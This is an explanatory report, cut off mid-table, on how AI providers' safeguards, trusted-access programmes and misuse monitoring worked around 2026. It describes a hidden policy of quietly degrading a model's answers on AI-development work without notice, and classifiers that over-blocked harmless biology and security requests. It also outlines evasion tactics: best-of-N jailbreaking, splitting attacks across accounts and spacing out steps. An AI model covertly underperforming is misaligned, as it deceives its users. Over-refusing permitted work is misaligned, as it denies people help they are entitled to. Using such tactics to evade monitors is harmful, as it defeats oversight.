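Legitimate biology often involves dangerous material. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why biology is difficult for the company's classifiers.

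Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and described the permitted uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier. The new version, announced on 7 August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results, discuss symptoms, help students and support clinicians in more of their work.

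Professional researchers still could not use Fable 5 for virology, toxicology or molecular design. Requests on these subjects went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development. Scientists would have to go through a programme for vetted users to get those abilities.

Dual-use requests remained blocked, so the size of the cut implies that most earlier fallbacks had affected people asking everyday medical or school questions. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report what share of those requests it missed. Outsiders can therefore see how much the update helped users, but not whether it let more dangerous requests through. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% cut more narrowly, as a drop in alarms on harmless requests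 about elementary biology and medicine.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 had a fourth set of restrictions, which Anthropic's launch announcement left out, on work to build the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic described them in the model's 319-page system card, its safety report. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reprints the passage. For such work, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or using a small amount of extra training. Fable 5 would not notify the user or fall back to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

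Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The company's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so such use was misuse in the sense that it broke the provider's rules, even when the research was harmless.

The reaction began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and the policy researcher Dean Ball called them "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Lambert found the visible filters, by contrast, frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its views (Interconnects, *Claude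 Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

One argument for keeping limits secret is security. Many automated jailbreaks try thousands of prompts and learn from each refusal, and an attacker learns much less from an answer that is only slightly worse. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why Anthropic did not also use hidden limits for hacking and biology if they resist attack better. The question exposes a weakness in this argument, because Anthropic was giving open notices on the subjects where a jailbreak could do the most harm.

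Secrecy also kept users from reporting a classifier's mistakes, because they didn't know it had misjudged them. Such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. AI safety researchers were especially at risk of being misjudged because much of their work resembles ordinary model development. According to the essay, several said they couldn't tell whether the limits applied to them and were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Even at a rate of 0.03%, many more people than those affected could doubt their results.

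Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Flagged requests about AI development now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. A commenter on the essay soon reported being switched to that model while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter found the work to be of high quality and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

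### The case for launching with broad blocks

Anthropic's argument for its visible blocks starts from the claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift. The company's own assessments support this claim for advanced biology and hacking but not for a question about a blood test, so the claim alone cannot justify the whole launch block.

Anthropic argues that it could not yet separate the dangerous requests from the rest. Skilled attackers present their work as ordinary research, and a classifier takes time to refine. The August update came two months after the launch, which is consistent with that.

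The argument also depends on a missed attack being far more costly than a false alarm. In simplified form, blocking a request is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *H* is the harm that blocking would prevent, and *C* is the cost of blocking a harmless request. Suppose a false alarm costs the user $10 and blocking would prevent $1 million of damage. Blocking then pays if more than about one request in 100,000 is harmful. If *H* is a $10 billion catastrophe, the figure is one in a billion, and the rule would block a schoolchild's homework.

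The result therefore depends heavily on *H*, which counts only the harm that blocking prevents. If the fallback model would give the same answer, *H* is close to zero. Fallback also lowers *C*, since the user still gets a fairly good answer. This is the best reason to prefer fallback to refusal, but it doesn't help a scientist who needs the stronger model.

Anthropic also reasoned that waiting for precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, that most customers rarely ask about the blocked subjects, and that it could narrow the blocks later. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would tune them over time.

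Critics can accept all of this and still object that an early launch benefits customers in general while the burden falls on biologists and security workers. Blocking security workers may even reduce safety, because defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them. Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Yet in July it still blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests, a category that includes finding flaws other tools can already find.

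Companies that build on the model have a different complaint. They depend on this safeguard but don't operate it, as the business research firm Forrester notes in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time, so an app that worked one day may get a different model's answers the next.

The case for broad blocks is strongest in biology, where one successful misuse could be catastrophic and most customers lose little from the blocks. It is weaker in cybersecurity, where the blocks stopped requests for help with much of the work that protects people from attack.

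### Narrower blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic narrowed the cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, saw about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the model search for software flaws. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model.

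The release also gave a fairly direct measure of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to hacking.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a scientific computing test, a gap small enough to be chance. But a general science test includes little of the work the safeguards target. Anthropic still warns security workers to expect high fallback rates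 and does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research.

Some false alarms also now cost the customer more. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and AI development to discourage organised attempts to probe the safeguards. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. A biologist whose harmless question sets off the classifier can pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

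## Identity checks and trusted access programmes

A provider has to know something about who is asking before it can safely give more help to a biologist whose harmless questions keep setting off a classifier. Rewording the questions can't solve the problem, because an attacker could use the same words.

### What a provider can learn about its customers

A provider knows little about the holder of an ordinary API account beyond an e-mail address, a payment method and the network address that the requests come from. A payment card links the account to somebody's bank records, but that person may not be the one using the account. A network address indicates a rough location but not citizenship. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to exclude foreign nationals from its two strongest models, the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real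 time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

Okta, a company that sells identity-management software, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began to require a government-issued ID and a live selfie from some new customers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes the company's scheme for security professionals, individual applicants should have their physical ID ready, not a photocopy. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

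An ID document shows that a real person opened the account, and a registration number shows that a company exists. Neither shows what work the applicant does, so the stricter programmes also require evidence of past work. For example, a security-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if it has recently received public credit for discovering a software flaw.

### Blocking one end user

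These checks cover the provider's direct customers. A provider knows a developer's end users only through safety identifiers, the anonymised codes that developers may attach to requests. If OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules on biology or chemistry, it blocks all later GPT-5 requests with that user's code. The app's other users are unaffected. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual code, even if the block was a mistake. For suspected hacking, OpenAI instead suspends the user's access temporarily, after a human review and warnings, and the developer can appeal.

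Suppose the tutoring app from the first section makes its codes by hashing each student's e-mail address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is hard to reverse. If OpenAI blocks one student's code, the student can register again with another address. The new address produces a new code, so the student looks to OpenAI like a different person with a clean record.

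OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which only the developer can do. An app that anyone can join with a free e-mail address will struggle to keep them out. One that requires a paid subscription or a school log-in has a better chance, but every extra step at registration may drive customers away. Developers have a reason to accept that risk, because repeated violations can lead OpenAI to cut off their whole organisation. Even a well-run app can only control its own registrations, so a person it has excluded may move to another app whose developer generates user codes differently or sends none to OpenAI.

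### Why the same request can deserve different answers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it pointed out that whether a dual-use request is safe to answer can depend on who sends it. An identity check might establish who the sender is, which a better text classifier can't do.

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed an early version of the idea. A provider would remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training data. It would then train a second version on the removed material and offer it through a separate API endpoint, with identity checks and close monitoring. Greenblatt assumed that building a biological weapon would take at least hundreds of requests. Even if monitoring caught only 5% of harmful requests, the provider would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one out of 100 (1 − 0.95^100).

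That calculation treats each request as an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic, since a disguise that works once may work again. It also assumes that one detection ends the attempt, which is true only if the provider checks users' identities. Otherwise, a banned user loses only an account and can come back under another name. A user whose passport the provider has seen can expect a lasting ban and perhaps a police investigation.

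Vetting can also lower the chance that an approved user's request is harmful. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 people who want help writing exploits plans to attack somebody. The provider vets them all and approves 80% of the honest applicants but only 2% of the attackers, so about 1 in 40,000 approved users is an attacker. The same request is then forty times less likely to be harmful. Under the rule in the last section, which weighs expected harm against the damage done by a false alarm, the provider can therefore answer many more dual-use questions from these users.

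In the example, the provider also turns away about 200 honest people for every attacker it stops. Vetting helps only if the provider approves attackers less often than honest applicants. A passport check alone hardly does that, because attackers have passports too. It makes users accountable, but the provider needs evidence about their work to establish that they have a legitimate reason to ask.

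### What the programmes relax

Trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI runs one, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, for security workers. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks, including penetration testing and writing exploits. Red customers can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and can apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical.

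The access levels don't relax safeguards equally for every model. OpenAI published Astra's hacking scores for Blue-level access, but Blue customers currently get Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red-level access reduces the model's refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend the reduction to Blue. For now, Blue users who want fewer refusals have to choose a less capable model such as GPT-6 Sol.

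In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a preview of Claude Mythos to large technology and cybersecurity firms it had chosen. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely and wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic said the preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the company added 150 organisations in June, in fields such as power and healthcare, for a total of about 200. It declined to name the new ones, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether it had chosen well.

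Anthropic said that month that it would expand its Cyber Verification Program, through which organisations could apply for access. Since October the programme has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access, without a new review for the models they already use.

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. In August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has published much less about how it selects scientists than about how it selects security workers.

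| Programme or tier | Who can qualify | What the provider relaxes | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Refusals of defensive work on several general models | Astra's standard safeguards stay on; no specialised models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses with separate approval | Refusals of authorised offensive work, including on Astra | GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
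| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development | The riskiest tests of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access (includes Glasswing members) | Organisations reviewed with the US government, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Acts banned in every tier |
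| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Professional biology research | All other safeguards, including those against hacking |

In every cybersecurity tier, Anthropic bans acts such as extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It also bans any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI bans hacking a system in any way its owner has not permitted. Both companies still rely partly on customers to tell the truth.

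Approval also doesn't remove safeguards from everything a customer does. An OpenAI customer must switch Daybreak on for particular projects or users, and may not use it in a product for the public. Otherwise a vetted company could pass its privileges on to thousands of unvetted people. Providers do allow supervised exceptions. OpenAI lets approved partners bring its cybersecurity models into their own products and services. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude on a client's behalf and hand over only finished, reviewed work. It doesn't yet accept products that let the client prompt the model directly.

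### Stolen log-ins and dishonest employees

A vetted account is a more attractive target than an ordinary one because anyone who steals it gains the access its owner was granted. The programmes therefore check how users log in as well as who they are. An individual with Daybreak Blue must register a physical security key, a small device whose secret can't be copied to another machine. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

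Anthropic concentrates on API keys, which work for anyone who has a copy. Its Defense Access customers must currently replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. This gives a thief much less time to use a stolen credential.

Strict log-in rules can also lock out an account's rightful owner. OpenAI warns that users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose their accounts permanently, because its support staff cannot bypass these rules.

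None of this stops a malicious insider, whose identity, employer and security key are all genuine. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires organisations to confirm that they carry out background checks. It also caps the number of users and counts every administrator towards the cap. If an API customer exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number of users comes down. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand.

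Defense Access, the lowest tier, is looser. It has no limit on users by default, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation. The application covers the organisation and the person applying, so other employees can receive relaxed safeguards without being checked individually. This is tolerable only because Defense Access permits less dangerous work. The lack of individual checks also explains why Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse after approval.

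The vetting can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### Independent researchers and applicants abroad

People who don't work for a security employer find many software flaws, and both companies offer them lower-tier access. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Individuals can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue. They can't apply for either company's offensive tiers, though OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception.

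An independent researcher can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not developing a full attack that uses it. The researcher can seek broader access by forming a company. Anthropic will consider a small testing firm for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, describes its services publicly and can document recent work.

In biology, a lone researcher has fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. This is reasonable because a university has safety rules, colleagues who may notice something odd, and someone the provider can hold responsible. But affiliation is only indirect evidence of good intentions, and an honest newcomer may look worse on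 paper than a dishonest employee of a respected laboratory.

Rejected applicants may also find it hard to learn what went wrong. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

Applicants outside the United States face a further obstacle. The June expansion of Glasswing included organisations in 15 countries, but when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave access only to some US organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. OpenAI's Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

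An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that location can count against an applicant. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the applicant to provide access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

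The worry about compelled access is reasonable, because vetting a security engineer gives no protection against a government that can order the engineer's employer to hand over its account. But country rules also exclude honest hospitals in such countries, whatever documents they submit, and those hospitals may run the same vulnerable software as an American hospital with access to Mythos. Country rules make the most sense for the offensive tiers, where diverted access would do the most damage. They are harder to defend for help with finding and fixing flaws in a user's own systems.

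### Resold accounts and regional limits

Regional limits apply to ordinary accounts too. Okta writes that China bans or blocks some American models, while providers withhold others over concerns about national security and distillation. In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its restrictions on subsidiaries that offered its services in unsupported regions such as China.

People who can't buy access directly, or who want it more cheaply, can turn to a grey market. Okta found sellers on messaging platforms and underground forums who offered discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. Some sellers pool many accounts and sell access to the pool. They say they can undercut the official price because they use free credits meant for new customers or start-ups, and Okta thinks some of their accounts were probably registered fraudulently.

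Two of the English-language services that Okta examined had fewer than 1,000 users each, one of them 881. Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger. The user counts came from status pages that the operators had left exposed. Okta sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Its findings are good evidence that the trade exists, but they don't reliably show how large it is. As a separate indication of scale, Anthropic says that distillation often involves thousands of fake accounts.

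Account pooling removes most of the value of an identity check. If 500 strangers share one account, the provider sees a single customer with an odd mix of interests. It can't tell who sent a dangerous request, and banning the account cuts off the other 499 users without identifying the one responsible. People who buy access this way also take risks, because the account's operator can read everything they send, sell it, or secretly supply a cheaper model than the one advertised.

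The resold models in Okta's examples were generally available ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, rather than the Mythos models that Anthropic keeps for vetted users, so the report is not evidence that people are trading in trusted access. A buyer of an ordinary account still faces the model's trained refusals and the provider's classifiers. The most serious consequence is that banned people can regain access. Requiring ID from every new customer would make large pools of accounts more expensive to assemble, but it would burden honest customers and exclude those without suitable documents.

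## Monitoring over time and the retention of customer data

An identity check happens once, and most classifiers judge one exchange at a time. A customer who has passed the check can still split a harmful project into requests that all look harmless. To notice this, the provider has to keep a record of requests and compare those sent over days or weeks. Banks, hospitals and law firms often don't want their provider to keep such a record.

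### Attacks spread over many requests

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

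Some attackers repeat one request instead of dividing it up. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier that checks each prompt in isolation might block 299 versions and miss the 300th, whereas a system that keeps a record of earlier attempts could restrict the account long before then.

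Someone using a stolen API key can also be hard to spot from single requests, because each may look ordinary on its own, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. AI agents can carry on an attacker's project across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

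### From topic clusters to a human reviewer

Anthropic uses several methods to monitor use across multiple exchanges. One tool sorts conversations into clusters by broad topic, so staff can see how common a subject is without reading the conversations one by one. If a cluster about fake online shops doubled in a month, for instance, staff would know they needed a better classifier for shopping fraud. The clusters don't identify the people responsible for misuse.

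Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to find those people. A language model writes a short summary of each interaction, and a second step analyses an account's summaries together. Anthropic applies this to possible hacking and to the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. The method can reveal misuse such as an automated influence campaign made up of posts that would each pass as one person's opinion. It can also clear people, as it did for the users whose conversations about Middle East news had set off the nuclear classifier.

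Staff also compare an account's activity with its usual pattern. Suppose a bank's API key normally sends 2,000 requests a day, during office hours, and one night it sends 40,000. A thief may have the key, or the bank may have launched a new product. This method needs little or no text, but it works poorly on a new account, which has no usual pattern. Anthropic's investigators also check their records against outside reports of attacks and watch hacker forums for signs of misuse.

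A human reviewer can then confirm or dismiss the flag. In an invented example, a small marketing firm sends several hundred requests in a week, including five that involve a haulage company called Tarn. The provider's classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.3.

| Day | Request | Classifier score | First-level summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Put 60 names and job titles into a spreadsheet | 0.01 | Formats a list of Tarn's staff |
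| Tuesday | Build a log-in page to match a screenshot | 0.06 | Copies the design of Tarn's log-in page |
| Wednesday | Write a polite notice about a new payroll system | 0.03 | Writes to Tarn's staff about their pay |
| Thursday | Explain why e-mails from a new web address go to spam | 0.05 | Helps a new address resembling Tarn's reach inboxes |
| Friday | Save what visitors type into a web form | 0.02 | Records entries on the copied log-in page |

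No single request comes close to the threshold. According to the second-level summary, the account has collected the names of Tarn's staff, copied their login page, written to them about their pay, and prepared to record what they type. Together, these actions look like phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites.

Weak clues can add up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is preparing a phishing attack, and each of these requests is three times as common among such accounts as among honest ones. A single request raises the chance of phishing from 0.01% to about 0.03%. If the clues are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, raising the chance to about 2.4%. The real figure should be higher, because few honest customers would make all five requests using the same company's name. But Tarn may have hired the firm to run a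 phishing test on its staff, a common training exercise. The provider therefore has good reason to have someone review the account, but not yet to close it.

The result also depends on what the first summaries keep. If Tuesday's summary had read only "builds a log-in page", the second step would have had no basis for connecting it with Monday's list.

### What zero data retention removes

OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, and these can contain requests, answers and classifier results. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to customers they approve.

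Companies have good reasons to want zero data retention. Their requests may contain medical records, confidential legal advice or unpublished financial results. Thieves can steal anything the provider stores, and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

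A provider can still do some monitoring without keeping the text. Anthropic keeps classifier results, so it can count how often a customer's requests are flagged. A provider can also compare the number and timing of requests with an account's usual pattern. But none of the marketing firm's five requests were flagged, and five requests among several hundred wouldn't change the traffic noticeably, so they could be detected only from their text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

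OpenAI partly makes up for the missing record with extra checks on individual requests. Besides suspending customers whose traffic repeatedly looks like hacking, it may block a single suspicious request from a customer with zero data retention, sometimes partway through an answer. This is sensible because OpenAI can't review the exchange later, but it probably interrupts honest security workers at those companies more often, and each check still examines only one request.

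### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for both models on every platform that offered them. Forrester noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Companies could keep those agreements for older models, but to use the new ones they had to turn on retention, at least in a separate workspace.

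By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. The company says it doesn't train on business customers' data without permission.

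Many regulated businesses understood the security argument but still could not use the models. If Anthropic stored their data, these businesses would have to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Some work under laws or professional rules that limit who may read a document, and these would have excluded a reviewer at Anthropic, however careful.

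The rule also hindered independent testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a record of the questions. If a test's questions leak, a high score may only show that the model was trained on them. Anthropic's promise not to train on the data would have reduced this risk, but the foundation would have had to trust Anthropic to keep that promise.

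In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Its examples are plausible, but they don't show how many attacks Anthropic caught with the stored data that other checks would have missed. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic hasn't argued that detection requires exactly 30 days.

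### Records in the customer's own cloud

On 19 August, OpenAI, the main competitor, instead announced a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to continue offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, for instance by restricting the account, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

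According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, when a classifier refers an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy of the text. If the customer also uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record.

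Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The data can stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Alerts go to the customer's own staff, who investigate them. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

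Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable models until the new system was ready, so they could use the models without the record that Anthropic had called essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts the arrangement to customers' own internal applications, which keeps out anonymous members of the public, and allows Anthropic to withdraw it. The real-time classifiers also stay on. These measures limit the risk, but the concession suggests that commercial pressure affected how strictly Anthropic applied its rule.

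Both systems had reached some customers by December. OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective, and its documentation now lists the system as an option for customers who set up their own storage. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. It worked on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, but support for Microsoft's Foundry service was still to come.

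| Arrangement | Record | Location | People who can read it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default logs | Requests, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | Default for most API services |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | All requests and answers | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | Default for Fable and Mythos models |
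| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Referred exchanges and a sample, for 30 days | Customer's cloud | Customer's staff | Phased rollout |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Requests and answers | Customer's cloud | Customer's staff | Public beta, not yet on Foundry |

The two new systems may differ most in how much they record. Anthropic's stores the customer's traffic, while OpenAI's stores only the exchanges that a classifier or a sampling rule selects. Suppose OpenAI's classifiers selected none of the marketing firm's five requests and the sampling rule selected one exchange in ten, an invented rate. The record would then have about an 8% chance of including at least two of the five requests and a 1 in 100,000 chance of including all five. OpenAI can raise those chances by setting its classifiers to select even mildly suspicious exchanges, but the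 customer would then have a larger record of sensitive text to protect.

In both designs, a monitoring program has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so customers still have to trust code that the provider wrote, even if none of the provider's employees can open the files.

### When customers investigate their own alerts

For many kinds of misuse, the customer is best placed to investigate. If an alert suggests that someone has stolen an employee's log-in, the customer can ask the employee. It also knows whether it authorised a security test, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. And it wants to stop the thief at least as much as the provider does.

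But the customer needs staff who can investigate suspected threats. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's system issues a "Safety Case" for each one, which contains no requests or answers. The customer's staff have to find the relevant text in their own storage and interpret it. Large banks have security teams for this. A smaller firm may leave the alerts unread, and it has never seen the attacks on other customers that would help it recognise a new technique.

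The provider also learns less from its mistakes. Anthropic doesn't use the content of these records to train its classifiers, and its staff can't read them to find out what caused a false alarm. Customers could volunteer that information, but those with the strictest privacy duties are the least likely to do so. Missed attacks are a worse problem because they produce no alert to prompt an investigation.

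### Attackers who use several companies' accounts

Suppose the phisher in the example had stolen log-ins from three companies and used the first company's account to format the staff list, the second's to build the page, and the third's to write the message. Each company would then hold one or two harmless pieces in its own storage, encrypted with its own key, and none could find the pattern even if it read everything it had stored.

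A provider could compare alerts from different customers. If five of them received the same rare alert on the same day, OpenAI would see five matching categories and could suspect a common cause. Comparing alerts doesn't help with pieces that seem too harmless to set one off. Anthropic designed its monitoring to work across sessions and accounts, but did not state in its announcement whether the monitoring can connect accounts that belong to different customers.

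The 30-day rule had part of this weakness too, because when customers used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the stored data already stayed with the cloud company. Under the new system, those cloud companies also run the monitoring for models they host, which makes it even harder for Anthropic to see all the traffic together. An attacker who splits work between Claude and another company's model escapes all of these systems unless the providers share information.

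An attacker may also avoid detection by spacing out the steps of an attack. If a system keeps 30 days of text and the attacker waits five weeks between steps, the record never contains two steps at once. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long its rolling window is. Providers could keep short summaries for longer than the full text, but those would still contain information about the customer's work.

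### When the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer fails if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A company set up as a front for criminals would have no reason to investigate itself. Each alert would also show the criminals which activity the monitor had flagged, so they could change their approach until the alerts stopped. A front company that controls the storage could try to delete the evidence, although OpenAI should at least be able to tell from its index that records are missing.

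Eligibility rules make this less likely. Both systems are for approved organisations, and a criminal group would find it hard to pass as a large bank. A dishonest employee at a real bank is a more realistic danger, and the design works fairly well against that as long as someone other than the employee reads the alerts.

The provider's other safeguards also stay in place, so classifiers can still block a request as it arrives. OpenAI can also act on an alert's category and severity without the customer's agreement. But Gogia describes the customer as holding the case and OpenAI as holding the alert, so the provider would have to make a serious accusation without seeing the evidence.

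For severe risks, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models, then store and read the exchanges its classifiers flag. OpenAI calls this Safety Retention and must first notify the customer in writing, which gives anyone misusing the models time to stop or move to another account.

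## Suspensions and bans, and where blocked users go

A provider that finds misuse has to decide how much access to take away, and from whom. An attacker will carry on if the provider does too little, but too broad a restriction can shut down a business because of something one of its users typed.

### OpenAI's steps, from a delayed answer to a lost account

OpenAI publishes separate steps for dangerous biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5 and for suspected hacking with models it rates High or Critical. The steps for hacking are in its guide to cybersecurity checks.

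| Step | Biology and chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
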